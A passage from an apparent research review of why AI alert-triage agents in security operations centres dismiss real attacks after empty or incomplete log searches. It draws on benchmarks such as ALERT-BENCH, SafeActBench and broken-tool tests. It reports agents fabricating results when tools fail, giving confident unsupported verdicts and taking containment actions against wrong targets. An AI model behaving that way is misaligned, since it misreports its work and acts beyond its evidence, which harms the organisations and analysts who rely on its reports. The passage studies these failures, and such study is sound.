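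Kirichenko and colleagues ran part of the benchmark on Tülu 3, an open series of models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, in which the model imitates sample responses and then learns from preferences between responses. It fell after the final stage, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program verifies as correct. They suspect that such a clear-cut reward teaches the model to give definite answers, which fits the scoring argument well. Because the copies come from the same model, differences in size or earlier training cannot account for the drop.

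Questions that left out a key detail, as the dog example does, fit this explanation less well, because abstention on them dropped sharply in the first stage, before any reward for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues think the sample responses may have included too few such questions. An alert with a missing log is closest to this type, so a triage agent might answer partly because its training contained few examples of declining to answer.

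Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering. On the benchmark, two of these models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built on. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but did not improve its abstention and sometimes made it worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

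As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, the 24 per cent figure comes from only two pairs of models, and both pairs are now old. Later studies mostly support the direction of the effect:

- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with their chat versions across six pairs. The reasoning models had the larger gap between answering and abstaining, which the paper attributes to their reasoning training.
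- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason harder made it abstain less often.
- *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found that increasing a model's size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters moved its abstention score by only a few points. Training it to tell good reasoning from bad added about 4 to 7 points at each size.

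Whether an agent stops when it should seems to depend more on what its training rewards than on whether it writes out its reasoning. The first of the three studies above reports, in its title, that a different reward improves abstention. Reasoning itself is probably not the cause. When *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) asked four models to reason step by step without any extra training, abstention accuracy fell by only 2.6 per cent on average. In Kaynar and colleagues' broken-tool tasks, agents fabricated more when the researchers removed their written reasoning.

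*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem can be solved, but fail to decline problems that can't be. If the same is true of triage agents, some of them already have a usable internal signal that evidence is missing, and the harder task would be making their verdicts reflect it.

### Instructions that don't cover failure

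Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software library that supplies the agent loop, the tool connections and a default system prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the default prompts of nine production frameworks, and none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool returned an error or an unusable result.

They then ran three of those prompts, unchanged, on their broken-tool test with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dishonest rate was 24.7 per cent with CrewAI's prompt, 13.4 per cent with LlamaIndex's and 12.1 per cent with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt also contains the firmest demand for a final answer, as one would expect if pressure to finish drives fabrication. But it is only one prompt, and it differs from the others in many ways. Only the CrewAI and LlamaIndex rates are comparable, because those runs showed the model a tool call that had already failed and asked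 for a single reply, while the smolagents runs let the model call the tool again.

Removing the instruction to trust the tool's output had only a modest effect, and when Sethi and colleagues worded it more strongly, the dishonest rate fell slightly, from 14.1 to 12.1 per cent. Telling the model to check the tool's response, without saying what it could do if the check failed, lowered the rate to 6.5 per cent. Requiring the model to declare the retrieval either "OK" or "FAILED" before answering lowered the rate to 0.9 per cent.

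The gap between those last two figures is the best evidence that models fabricate partly because nobody has given them another way to finish. The successful instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including empty results and redacted values, so some of its effect may come from the list.

A triage system can prevent an agent from reporting that it doesn't know. Developers often have the model return its verdict in a fixed format, or schema, and the surrounding software rejects any value outside a permitted list. Suppose the list contains only "malicious" and "benign", and the agent gets zero rows from the finance employee's offline laptop. It has learned nothing about the laptop, and most alerts of this type are harmless. Even an honest, well-calibrated model would return "benign" because that is the likelier of the two permitted values, and the ticket would show this base-rate guess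 as a finding.

The agent could still mention the gap in its written justification, but software that reads only the verdict field would close the alert anyway. A confidence score doesn't solve this either, because a score of 82 per cent looks the same whether it comes from the base rate or from an investigation. A justification field may make the problem worse, since the agent has to write something in support of a verdict it had no evidence for.

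Zhu and colleagues saw a jump in false claims when users demanded a choice between fixed answers. This suggests that the pressure to choose can be strong, although they did not test triage verdicts. A two-value schema necessarily prevents an agent from reporting insufficient evidence, but we can only infer how many extra dismissals this causes in a real SOC.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

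If missing instructions were the whole explanation, agents that were free to stop would do so when their evidence ran out. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had this freedom. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases across customer service, engineering, legal and financial work, research assistance, smart-home control and healthcare. In most cases, the agent has to look things up and then decide whether to make a change, such as issuing a refund.

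Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before issuing it, the agent should confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that the rules allow a refund and that the amount is right. If the agent looks up a different charge for the same amount, the refund may still be correct, but the agent had no evidence for it. A grader that checked only the final account balance would not detect that the agent lacked evidence.

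SafeActBench uses an ordinary program to replay the agent's tool calls and check whether the agent had each required fact before it acted. Human reviewers audited 300 of the program's judgements on agents' actions and disagreed with five.

Lin and colleagues tested five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each model in two harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop and gives it tools), for a total of ten configurations. One harness was the one associated with that model, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the other was the same for all five.

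In 131 of the cases, the right outcome was a single action after a proper investigation. Depending on the configuration, 37.0 to 66.9 per cent of agents' first attempts at an action came before the evidence was complete. The figure was 38.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 45.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 in Codex.

Agents that finished investigating before they acted usually took the right action. Their success rate was between 93.2 and 100 per cent in nine configurations and 83.3 per cent in the tenth. This suggests that agents' main weakness is deciding when to act. However, the runs in which agents finished investigating may have been easier, which would inflate those success rates.

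Agents do much better when somebody else has gathered the evidence. On 100 of the same cases, three configurations judged a proposed action correctly 95 to 99 per cent of the time when they were given all the evidence, but succeeded 28 to 52 per cent of the time when they had to find the evidence and put the action together themselves.

Part of that gap comes from the extra work of constructing the action. A second comparison supplied the proposed action in both conditions and balanced the cases between allowing, blocking and deferring it. The advantage of having the evidence supplied shrank to between 5 and 22 percentage points in seven configurations and reversed in an eighth. The other two had too few complete runs to compare. A triage agent that is good at answering questions about finished case files may therefore do worse when it has to run the searches itself.

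Another 175 cases called for the agent to investigate fully and then take no action. Agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7 to 62.9 per cent of these runs. Dismissing an alert is a little like both kinds of case, because it closes the ticket and ends the investigation. An agent that dismisses an alert before it has the evidence has acted too early and stopped looking too early, even though dismissal can look cautious.

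### When the decisive record is missing

Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases. They tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen this way, each in its associated harness, but not the Claude or GPT models. Without the record, the share of runs in which the agent acted fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, but agents still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 per cent of runs.

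In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent had called the tool that normally supplies it. Agents also queried that tool more often when the record was missing than when it was available. DeepSeek's average rose from 1.12 queries to 2.57. Lin and colleagues caution that calling the tool does not prove that the agent noticed the record was missing before it acted. Even so, it seems unlikely that so many agents simply forgot to look.

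The researchers then varied what they told the agent, with the record still missing. The table shows how many of the 43 runs ended in an action.

| Change, with the record still missing | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Urgent wording | 18 | 18 | 23 of 42 |
| Relevant tool responses supplied directly | 18 | 14 | 13 |
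| Requester claims the record was checked and is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The warning resembles one a SOC engineer might add to a triage prompt after an alert was wrongly dismissed, and it had no clear effect on any of the three models. A sample of 43 could hide a modest benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up. Urgent wording had no clear effect either. Supplying the tool responses directly helped Qwen, but the results for the other two models were inconclusive. When the researchers added irrelevant records to those responses, agents made about one more query per run with no clear change in how often they acted, so more searching is weak evidence of more caution.

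The reassuring claim in the last row reduced actions to between 14 and 23 per cent of runs, although one might expect reassurance to make agents act more often. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with what they have found than to a simple absence of evidence. The claim may also have drawn attention to the missing record by mentioning it, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, agents reacted more readily to an explicit claim than to missing evidence alone.

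When DeepSeek and GLM ran in the shared harness on matching cases, they acted about equally often whether a record was missing or contradictory. Contradictory records had seemed to stop agents more often than missing ones, because actions fell by 55 to 70 points when the researchers changed a record in 22 cases so that it ruled the action out. However, that comparison used a different set of cases from the main experiment.

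An agent can be right not to act and still report the wrong verdict. In one published run, Claude Opus 5 had to assess a request to backdate a subscription refund. It searched for proof of the cancellation and found no records. It correctly withheld the refund but reported the outcome as "block", meaning that the refund should not go ahead. The right answer, which was available to it, was "defer", meaning that there was not yet enough information to decide. An agent makes the same mistake in alert triage when it treats an empty log search as proof that a laptop is clean. The researchers chose the refund case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

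### How well the explanations fit triage agents

None of these experiments used a SOC agent. Of the three explanations, the effect of instructions is the most likely to apply to SOC agents. Sethi and colleagues demonstrated it by changing only the prompt, and a schema without a value for insufficient evidence restricts any model in the same way. A SOC can also check for this problem by reading its prompt and list of verdicts.

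Tests on SafeActBench, which included current models, provide good evidence that agents act prematurely, but applying this finding to triage takes more judgement. Each SafeActBench case lists the facts an agent needs before it may act. Alerts have no such list, and two experienced analysts may disagree about whether the laptop's history is essential or merely useful. The figure of 37 to 67 per cent therefore has no direct equivalent in triage until somebody writes down what each type of alert requires.

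Scoring is the most indirect of the three causes. Popular benchmarks reward guessing, and Tülu 3 abstained less after training that rewarded correct answers, but the link between this pressure and a particular commercial agent dismissing a particular alert is an inference. Buyers usually can't see how a vendor trained or selected its model, but they can ask how the vendor grades it and whether "insufficient evidence" ever scores higher than a wrong "benign".

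## How empty searches lead agents to dismiss real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues gave agents security alerts and a working SIEM, and recorded every search. Most of the experiments described so far instead involved broken tools or withheld records, in tasks such as refunds and revenue totals. Each of the five versions of the agent that Tsegai and colleagues ran missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. An agent whose searches all came back empty was far more likely to dismiss an attack.

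### One benchmark, five versions of the agent

In ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark of replayed company logs, the SIEM is Wazuh, an open-source product, and annotations in the logs mark which events belong to an attack. The agent receives only one alert. It can list other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or username, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns, and look up a machine by its identifier. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert, and the correct answer stays hidden until it decides.

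All five versions used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same tools and the same 1,247 alerts (225 from the attack and 1,022 benign). They differed only in how they organised the model's reasoning:

- Direct-Prompt reads the alert, makes up to three tool calls and decides in a single pass.
- ReAct makes up to five calls and chooses each one after reading the previous result.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision.
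- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own decision and may then change it, with up to seven calls in total.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes questions that would test its decision, answers them and may then change it, with up to ten calls.

The table shows the errors each version made. The paper gives some counts, and the rest follow from its published rates and totals.

| Version | Attacks missed (of 225) | False-negative rate (%) | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
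|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4 | 1 |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6 | 15 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1 | 65 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2 | 3 |
| CoVe | 158 | 70.2 | 69 |

The errors were mostly missed attacks. Direct-Prompt missed 91 attacks and escalated only one benign alert in the test, although an analyst would gladly have reviewed a few dozen more harmless alerts to catch some of those attacks. Self-Consistency sent the fewest alerts to analysts, 8.5 per cent, and dismissed more than half of the attacks.

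Extra computation did not help. Direct-Prompt used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 5,000 per alert, and was right significantly more often than each of the other versions. CoVe used about 33,000 per alert and did worst. Some of the other versions were too close to rank.

The same model and tools could have caught most of the missed attacks. Between them, the five versions escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88 per cent, while the best single version escalated 60 per cent. To check whether some attacks looked identical to harmless activity, Tsegai and colleagues searched the logs for lines labelled harmless that matched an attack alert in everything except the time and process number. They found matches for only three of the 225 alerts.

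### Dismissals after empty searches

The search logs show that the agents dismissed many of these attacks after their searches returned no records. Tsegai and colleagues separated the investigations in which at least one search returned records from those in which none did. The table gives the share of attack alerts that the agent dismissed in each group, for the three versions with published rates. The counts in brackets are calculated from those rates.

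| Version | Dismissed when no search returned records | Dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% (44 of 55) | 27.6% (47 of 170) |
| ReAct | 98.6% (69 of 70) | 30.3% (47 of 155) |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% (50 of 52) | 37.6% (65 of 173) |

Self-Consistency and CoVe followed the same pattern, and four of the five versions dismissed at least 88 per cent of attacks when they found nothing. On benign alerts, the dismissal rate changed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether a search returned records, because the agents dismissed nearly all of those alerts either way.

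The counts also help explain why ReAct did worse than the simpler Direct-Prompt. Each version missed 47 attacks after finding some records. After finding none, ReAct missed 69 and Direct-Prompt missed 44, which accounts for the whole difference of 25 attacks. ReAct found no records somewhat more often than Direct-Prompt, and it almost never escalated when that happened.

Repeated empty searches tended to make agents more likely to dismiss real attacks. ReAct escalated 86.5 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9 per cent after two empty results. Self-Refine's rate fell from 84.2 per cent to 49.1 per cent after two empty results, and to 18.6 per cent after three or more. Analysts may recognise the habit of treating each empty search as another reason to move on, even if all the searches were in the wrong place.

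However, empty searches explain only some of the wrong dismissals. Across the five versions, the agents made 602 wrong dismissals, and in 211 of them no search had returned a record. In the other 391, about 65 per cent, the agent had retrieved at least one record. Some of those investigations also included empty results, but an agent that never misread an empty search would still have missed many attacks.

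### How much an empty search should count

Whether an empty search is a good reason to close an alert depends on how often the same search would come back empty for an attack and for harmless activity. Let p be the probability of an attack before the search, a the chance of an empty result if the alert is an attack, and b the chance of one if it is benign. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack after an empty result is:

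p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In ALERT-BENCH, 225 of the 1,247 alerts are attacks, so p is 18.04 per cent. Suppose the agent looks for a known password stealer on the right laptop, in the right hours, under the right file names. That search might come back empty for 10 per cent of attacks and 90 per cent of benign alerts. After an empty result, the probability of an attack would be 0.1804 × 0.1 / (0.1804 × 0.1 + 0.8196 × 0.9), or 2.4 per cent. For many kinds of alert, that would be a fair reason to close the alert.

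Now suppose the agent searches too short a period or filters on the wrong field, so that the search comes back empty for 80 per cent of attacks. An empty result then lowers the probability of an attack only to 16.4 per cent. If the log source has stopped sending data, as on the finance employee's laptop, every search comes back empty, whether or not there was an attack, and the probability does not change.

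| Search (illustrative figures) | Empty if attack (%) | Empty if benign (%) | Probability of attack after an empty result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aimed | 10 | 90 | 2.4 |
| Badly aimed | 80 | 90 | 16.4 |
| Dead log source | 100 | 100 | 18.0 |

All three searches return the same response, a success status and zero rows. To judge how much to lower its suspicion, the agent needs details about the search, such as whether the source was live and whether an attack would have left a record there.

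Repeating a badly aimed search adds little. Even if such searches were fully independent, two empty results would lower the probability only to 14.8 per cent, and three to 13.4 per cent. Real searches are rarely independent, since an agent that has the wrong machine name will probably use it again. ReAct's fall from 86.5 to 11.9 per cent therefore looks far too steep, unless its searches were much better than these.

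The paper's counts suggest that when agents dismissed alerts without retrieving any records, they did about as well as they would have by closing the same number of alerts at random. Across all five versions, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts this way. Of these, 937 were benign and 211 were attacks, so 18.4 per cent of the dismissals were wrong. Attacks made up 18.0 per cent of all alerts. This comparison is calculated from the published counts and does not appear in the paper.

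Agents dismissed the alert without finding any records in 18.8 per cent of investigations of attack alerts (211 of 1,125) and 18.3 per cent of investigations of benign alerts (937 of 5,110). Because these rates are nearly equal, a failed search gave, on average, almost no information about whether an alert was an attack, about as little as searching a dead source would, even though the logs were live.

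This is a pooled average in which each alert can count up to five times. It may well obscure some good searches among many useless ones. It also leaves out the few alerts that agents escalated after finding nothing, but including them would not change the figure much.

A SOC would have trouble noticing the problem from its closed tickets. In this test, 81.6 per cent of the dismissals made without records were correct, simply because most alerts were benign. The share would be even higher where attacks are rarer.

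In one published case, AIDA, the multi-agent system that Tsegai and colleagues built after the study, closed an alert about a real attack after a poorly chosen search. The attacker had requested one web path after another, and the agent searched for the path named in the alert. That path had been requested only once, so the search returned only the original alert. A search for the attacker's address would probably have found the other requests.

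### Complete and partial records

Agents make these dismissals without judging whether the evidence covers the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement separately from the rest of a triage agent's work. Under the paper's definition, a model may answer "no" because something is absent from the evidence only if the evidence is complete for whatever it covers and covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise, the model should answer "unknown".

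Their example is a question about whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The model is given a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or the complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. In triage, the laptop's full process log for those hours is like the official index, and the first results of a SIEM search are like the top 20.

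Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of such items. The two items in a pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in how they describe the source. A model that gives the same answer every time, whether "no" or "unknown", fails half of the items. The researchers tested three fairly small models. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" to 37.2 per cent of the items whose answer was unknown, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 40.8 per cent and Gemma-4-12B to 76.0 per cent.

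Stating the rule in the prompt lowered these rates to 26.9, 13.3 and 44.6 per cent, but the improvement depended heavily on how the source was described. When the text stated whether the list was complete, Haiku got both cases in a pair right, one complete and one partial, 97.8 per cent of the time. That fell to 10.6 per cent when it had to infer completeness from the kind of source. In such implicit cases, the three models usually treated the source as complete. Across the main prompts, they recognised complete sources at least 82 per cent of the time and partial ones at most 28 per cent.

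The same weakness appeared when Min and colleagues used lists of titles from real conference proceedings, although its size varied a lot. Qwen, given the rule, correctly answered "unknown" for every partial list, while Haiku did so for 3 per cent and Gemma for none. (Qwen was so cautious under that prompt that it never accepted a complete list either.)

These were reading questions, with no SIEM and no alerts. But only the coverage changed within each pair, so the models' errors must come from how they handled coverage. ALERT-BENCH cannot isolate that cause. A SIEM's response to an empty search is usually the implicit kind, which gives only the number of rows, so the agent has to work out whether the search could have found anything.

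### Why a second look made things worse

One remedy is to have the agent check its work before it closes the ticket. In both Self-Refine and CoVe, the model does this check in the same context where it made its decision.

Self-Refine changed 95 decisions during its review, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. Most of the changes (73) turned dismissals into escalations, and the number of benign alerts sent to analysts rose from 8 to 65. Even so, Self-Refine caught slightly fewer attacks after the review than before it (110 against 116, calculated from the published scores).

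CoVe's review was even more harmful. It changed 157 decisions, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. It turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. It turned the other 78 decisions from dismissals into escalations, most of which were false alarms. CoVe would have been one of the better versions if it had kept its first decisions.

Tsegai and colleagues attribute this to the lack of new evidence. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the review had not retrieved any new records, so the model was reinterpreting what it already had. An empty search can be read as proof of safety or as grounds for suspicion, and asking the model again may just produce the other reading. This explanation fits CoVe less well, since its checking questions were supposed to send it back to the logs and it was allowed more tool calls than Self-Refine.

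Min and colleagues similarly found that asking models to check their own answers mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Self-checking cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers from 26.9 to 8.8 per cent, but it raised the share of questions Qwen answered "unknown" when the evidence did settle them from 13.2 to 42.3 per cent. For Haiku and Gemma, unjustified "no" answers became more common.

One result seems to point the other way. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), agents answered questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company by querying 57 tables of its security logs. Each answer scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for finding facts along the way. GPT-4o averaged 0.273 with one attempt, and 0.505 with up to three attempts and a written critique of each failure.

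But the agent tried again only after a grader with access to the right answer marked its previous attempt wrong. Repeated attempts without any critique reached 0.473, and under a different prompt the critique added nothing. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra attempts and from feedback on which answers were wrong, but a triage agent has no grader to provide that feedback when it dismisses an attack.

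### No extra effort before closing an alert

People rarely review dismissed alerts, so an agent should search harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. None of the five versions did so consistently. They made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many tool calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

Most of the agents had less evidence when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated it, measured by the number of searches that returned records. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. The averages were 2.84 and 3.66 for Self-Consistency, 1.68 and 2.55 for CoVe, and 1.35 and 1.61 for Self-Refine. Only Direct-Prompt showed no difference.

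These averages partly repeat the finding about empty searches, since agents that dismiss alerts after finding nothing will have few records behind their dismissals. They also combine attack and benign alerts, and a routine mail login may leave less to find than an attack. These explanations account less well for the count of all tool calls. The design of the five versions did not require agents to investigate more fully before closing an alert, and they mostly did not do so unprompted.

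### How far the ALERT-BENCH results reach

The miss rates come from one attack. Tsegai and colleagues chose the scenario with the fewest alerts of the eight available, which made it affordable to run five versions. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from a search for hidden web directories, 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software, three from service scanning, and two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. We can therefore learn very little from the study about how agents treat a stolen password or a patient intruder. The team also ran a second scenario with more varied attacks, but only with AIDA.

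According to the paper's breakdown by detection rule, two rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A script that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms. The agents could not have known this in advance, and in most companies web-server errors are often harmless. Still, the benchmark was easier than it looks for anyone who knew the environment, and an agent's score depends largely on how it treats web-server error alerts.

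GPT-4.1 is also well behind the models that a SOC would buy today. It scored 0.338 on Wu and colleagues' log questions, where GPT-5.1 later scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. A current model would probably write better queries and so get fewer empty results. But the behaviour of newer models on incomplete file reviews and missing records gives some reason to doubt that it would interpret an empty result more carefully. Each version also ran only once per alert, so the study does not show how much results would vary between runs.

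Empty searches are associated with dismissals, but they may not cause them. An isolated event leaves few traces nearby, so it might both produce empty searches and look harmless on its own. An agent that has already decided an alert is trivial might also search carelessly. Most of the attacks that one version missed were caught by another, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. A proper test would keep the alert and the search the same and vary only the result, which Tsegai and colleagues did not do.

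Experiments of that kind have been done outside security. Kaynar and colleagues found that swapping the content of a tool's response changed how often agents fabricated. Min and colleagues varied only the coverage of a source. Lin and colleagues withheld a decisive record and found that agents still acted in about half of the runs. Together with the ALERT-BENCH traces, these experiments make it likely that empty results cause some of the wrong dismissals, but they don't establish how many.

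### Other tests of security agents

Results from other security benchmarks vary widely, and much of the variation depends on whether the agent has to find the evidence itself. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models an alert and a file of the surrounding network traffic, and asked whether the alert was genuine. GPT-5 was right on 98 of 100 alerts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 96. A second set of 35 alerts included only five attacks, which made detection harder to judge. Each model caught four of them.

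In that test, each file held about 10,000 packets, and the study assumes that all the evidence the analysis needs is intact and accessible. A model could fail by misreading the file, but it could hardly fail by searching the wrong machine or by mistaking a log source that had stopped reporting for one with nothing to report. A buyer who sees a figure like 98 per cent should therefore ask whether the model had to find the evidence or was given it. *From Alert to Evidence* (Blackard, 2026), a SANS paper on forensic triage, makes a related distinction between tools that summarise an alert and investigations, which usually need more than one set of observations.

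Jajodia and colleagues also tested models on 229 questions across 25 longer investigations and sorted the failures by type. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8 per cent of the questions and answered 19.2 per cent wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on only 0.4 per cent and answered 14.9 per cent wrongly. GPT-5 did better overall, but most of its failures were confident wrong answers. An analyst can take over when an agent gives up, but may not notice a wrong answer because it looks like finished work.

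When agents have to search, their skill with queries matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues did not tell agents how the log tables were organised, so they had to discover the structure themselves. Across models, the share of queries that succeeded correlated closely with the final score (0.86). GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when the researchers removed the tables of existing security alerts and left only the raw logs. That left GPT-4o in roughly the position of an analyst facing an attack that no detection rule has recognised. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a test by Chona and colleagues in which agents had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without any hints, and current frontier models failed badly.

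None of these question sets tests the decision that agents got wrong in ALERT-BENCH. Every question in Wu and colleagues' benchmark has an answer in the tables, so an agent that finds nothing always has reason to keep looking, whereas a triage agent does not know whether there is anything to find.

Thin evidence does not always lead to dismissal. *SIR-Bench*, a paper from Amazon Web Services (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), tested the company's own investigation agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents and false alarms. The agent caught 461 of 475 attacks (97.1 per cent) and correctly cleared 73.4 per cent of the false alarms. It was weakest on malicious files running on a machine, where it found 18 per cent of the facts that experts expected a good investigation to uncover. The agent had only CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity, which does not record what happens inside a machine.

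In that category, the agent still caught 96.3 per cent of the attacks but cleared only 47.8 per cent of the false alarms. When it lacked evidence, it mostly escalated. (The figures for the separate categories imply about 100 false alarms in total, not the 85 reported, so they are best read as approximate.) An agent can evidently be built to respond cautiously to missing evidence, though this creates more work for analysts.

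Two things could explain the difference from ALERT-BENCH. Attacks made up 60 per cent of Amazon's cases, so "attack" was the better guess when an agent had no evidence, whereas in ALERT-BENCH the better guess was "benign". Begimher and colleagues also weighted their main score heavily towards catching attacks, because they considered wrong dismissals more likely than false alarms to come from hallucination or superficial reasoning. If they developed the agent to do well on that score, it would have learned to escalate uncertain cases.

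An agent that can respond to attacks may err by doing too much. *OpenSec* (2026) put models in charge of 40 simulated incidents, with tools for containing an attack. GPT-5.2 took a containment step in every incident, on average at about its fourth move. Only 37.5 per cent of its containment actions came after it had fetched trusted evidence about the target, and in 82.5 per cent of the incidents at least one action hit the wrong target. It identified the real threat but failed to check the other targets before acting on them, much as the triage agents closed alerts without checking whether their searches could have found anything.

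## What an unsupported verdict does to the rest of the workflow

Depending on how the SOC has set up its software, a triage verdict can close a ticket, cut a laptop off from the network, pass into a summary that another agent reads, or stay in the case records that agents consult when a similar alert arrives. An unsupported verdict does different damage in each case. SOCs mostly rely on a human analyst to catch the mistake, but in one trial, a wrong "not malicious" verdict from an AI made professional analysts much more likely to miss an attack.

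### Alerts closed for good

If a thief made the sign-in from the unfamiliar country and the agent closed the alert with its note about a hotel, the thief still has the password. The ticket may never be reviewed again, a risk that Tsegai and colleagues spell out in one of their prompts.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft agent that reads emails employees report as suspicious. The agent is designed to resolve the emails it judges harmless, so analysts see only the ones it judges malicious.

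An attack can still be caught after a wrong dismissal, because many attacks set off several alerts. If an agent had a 50 per cent chance of dismissing each alert, independently of the others, it would miss an attack that raised three alerts only 12.5 per cent of the time. But the dismissals are unlikely to be independent, because an offline laptop leaves the same gap in every investigation that needs its logs, and an agent that misreads the gap once will probably misread it again.

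Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured lost attacks separately from wrongly closed alerts. The study simulated 26 types of attack on a large company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Language models removed 90 per cent of the false positives they saw, but for 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks they also removed every alert, leaving analysts none to find. By default the simulator logs every layer of its network, so broken log sources did not cause these losses. A real SOC with gaps in its logs might well lose more.

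### Accounts and machines wrongly isolated

A wrong "malicious" verdict does harm quickly if the agent can lock accounts or isolate machines. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) give a real example from a university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that reports a computer's public address, which triggered a rule because some password stealers use such services. The alert's reference section linked to a sample of one stealer as background. Their agent, the Companion, reported the sample as though it were on that machine, although its draft also said it had found no matching activity there.

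An analyst closed the ticket as benign. The Companion's tools could only read data, so the error wasted some time but did no other harm. An agent with permission to isolate machines could have taken that computer off the network because of a link in the alert's documentation.

How much harm an unsupported verdict does depends on the machine involved. Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, that the same suspicious activity calls for different responses on a laptop, a backup server and a payment system. An agent that doesn't know what a server is for could halt sales or cut the company off from its backups.

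Wrong isolations are easier to notice than wrong dismissals because an employee who loses access to a laptop will usually call the help desk within the hour, whereas a wrongly dismissed attack produces no such call. A SOC that adjusts its agent mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it dismiss more alerts.

### Summaries that later agents treat as fact

Many SOC systems divide an investigation among several agents, and the later ones may see only what the earlier ones wrote. The blog post *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* describes such a system, which Elastic's own security team uses to triage alerts. An investigating agent searches the logs and writes a report with a verdict. A summarising agent then turns the report into the comment that analysts read.

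The summarising agent has no tools, and its prompt prohibits running queries or making investigative decisions. If the investigating agent invents a hotel network, the summarising agent cannot check it. The prompt also specifies a one- or two-sentence summary for an analyst with five seconds to spare, with "no jargon, no hedging". The summary could easily omit a caveat such as "the laptop's logs were unavailable". Elastic does keep a confidence figure and links to the queries in the comment, so an analyst with more time can rerun the searches.

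Nobody seems to have measured how often a false statement survives this kind of handover in a SOC. The closest evidence comes from software auditing. Liu and Gao (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026) asked language models whether C or C++ functions were vulnerable, and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some of the notes were false, listing either a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and 11 model configurations.

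False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. Prompt instructions did not reliably fix this. One telling models to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well at first but failed on new data.

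A later agent may well accept "No suspicious activity on the device" without checking, because an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. An alarm would give it something specific to look for. The models in Liu and Gao's study could have checked every note by reading the function, which they had in full, but a later agent in a SOC would have to run new searches, which is more work. However, the study covered code review, which is a different task, and the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

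### Closure reasons that agents reuse

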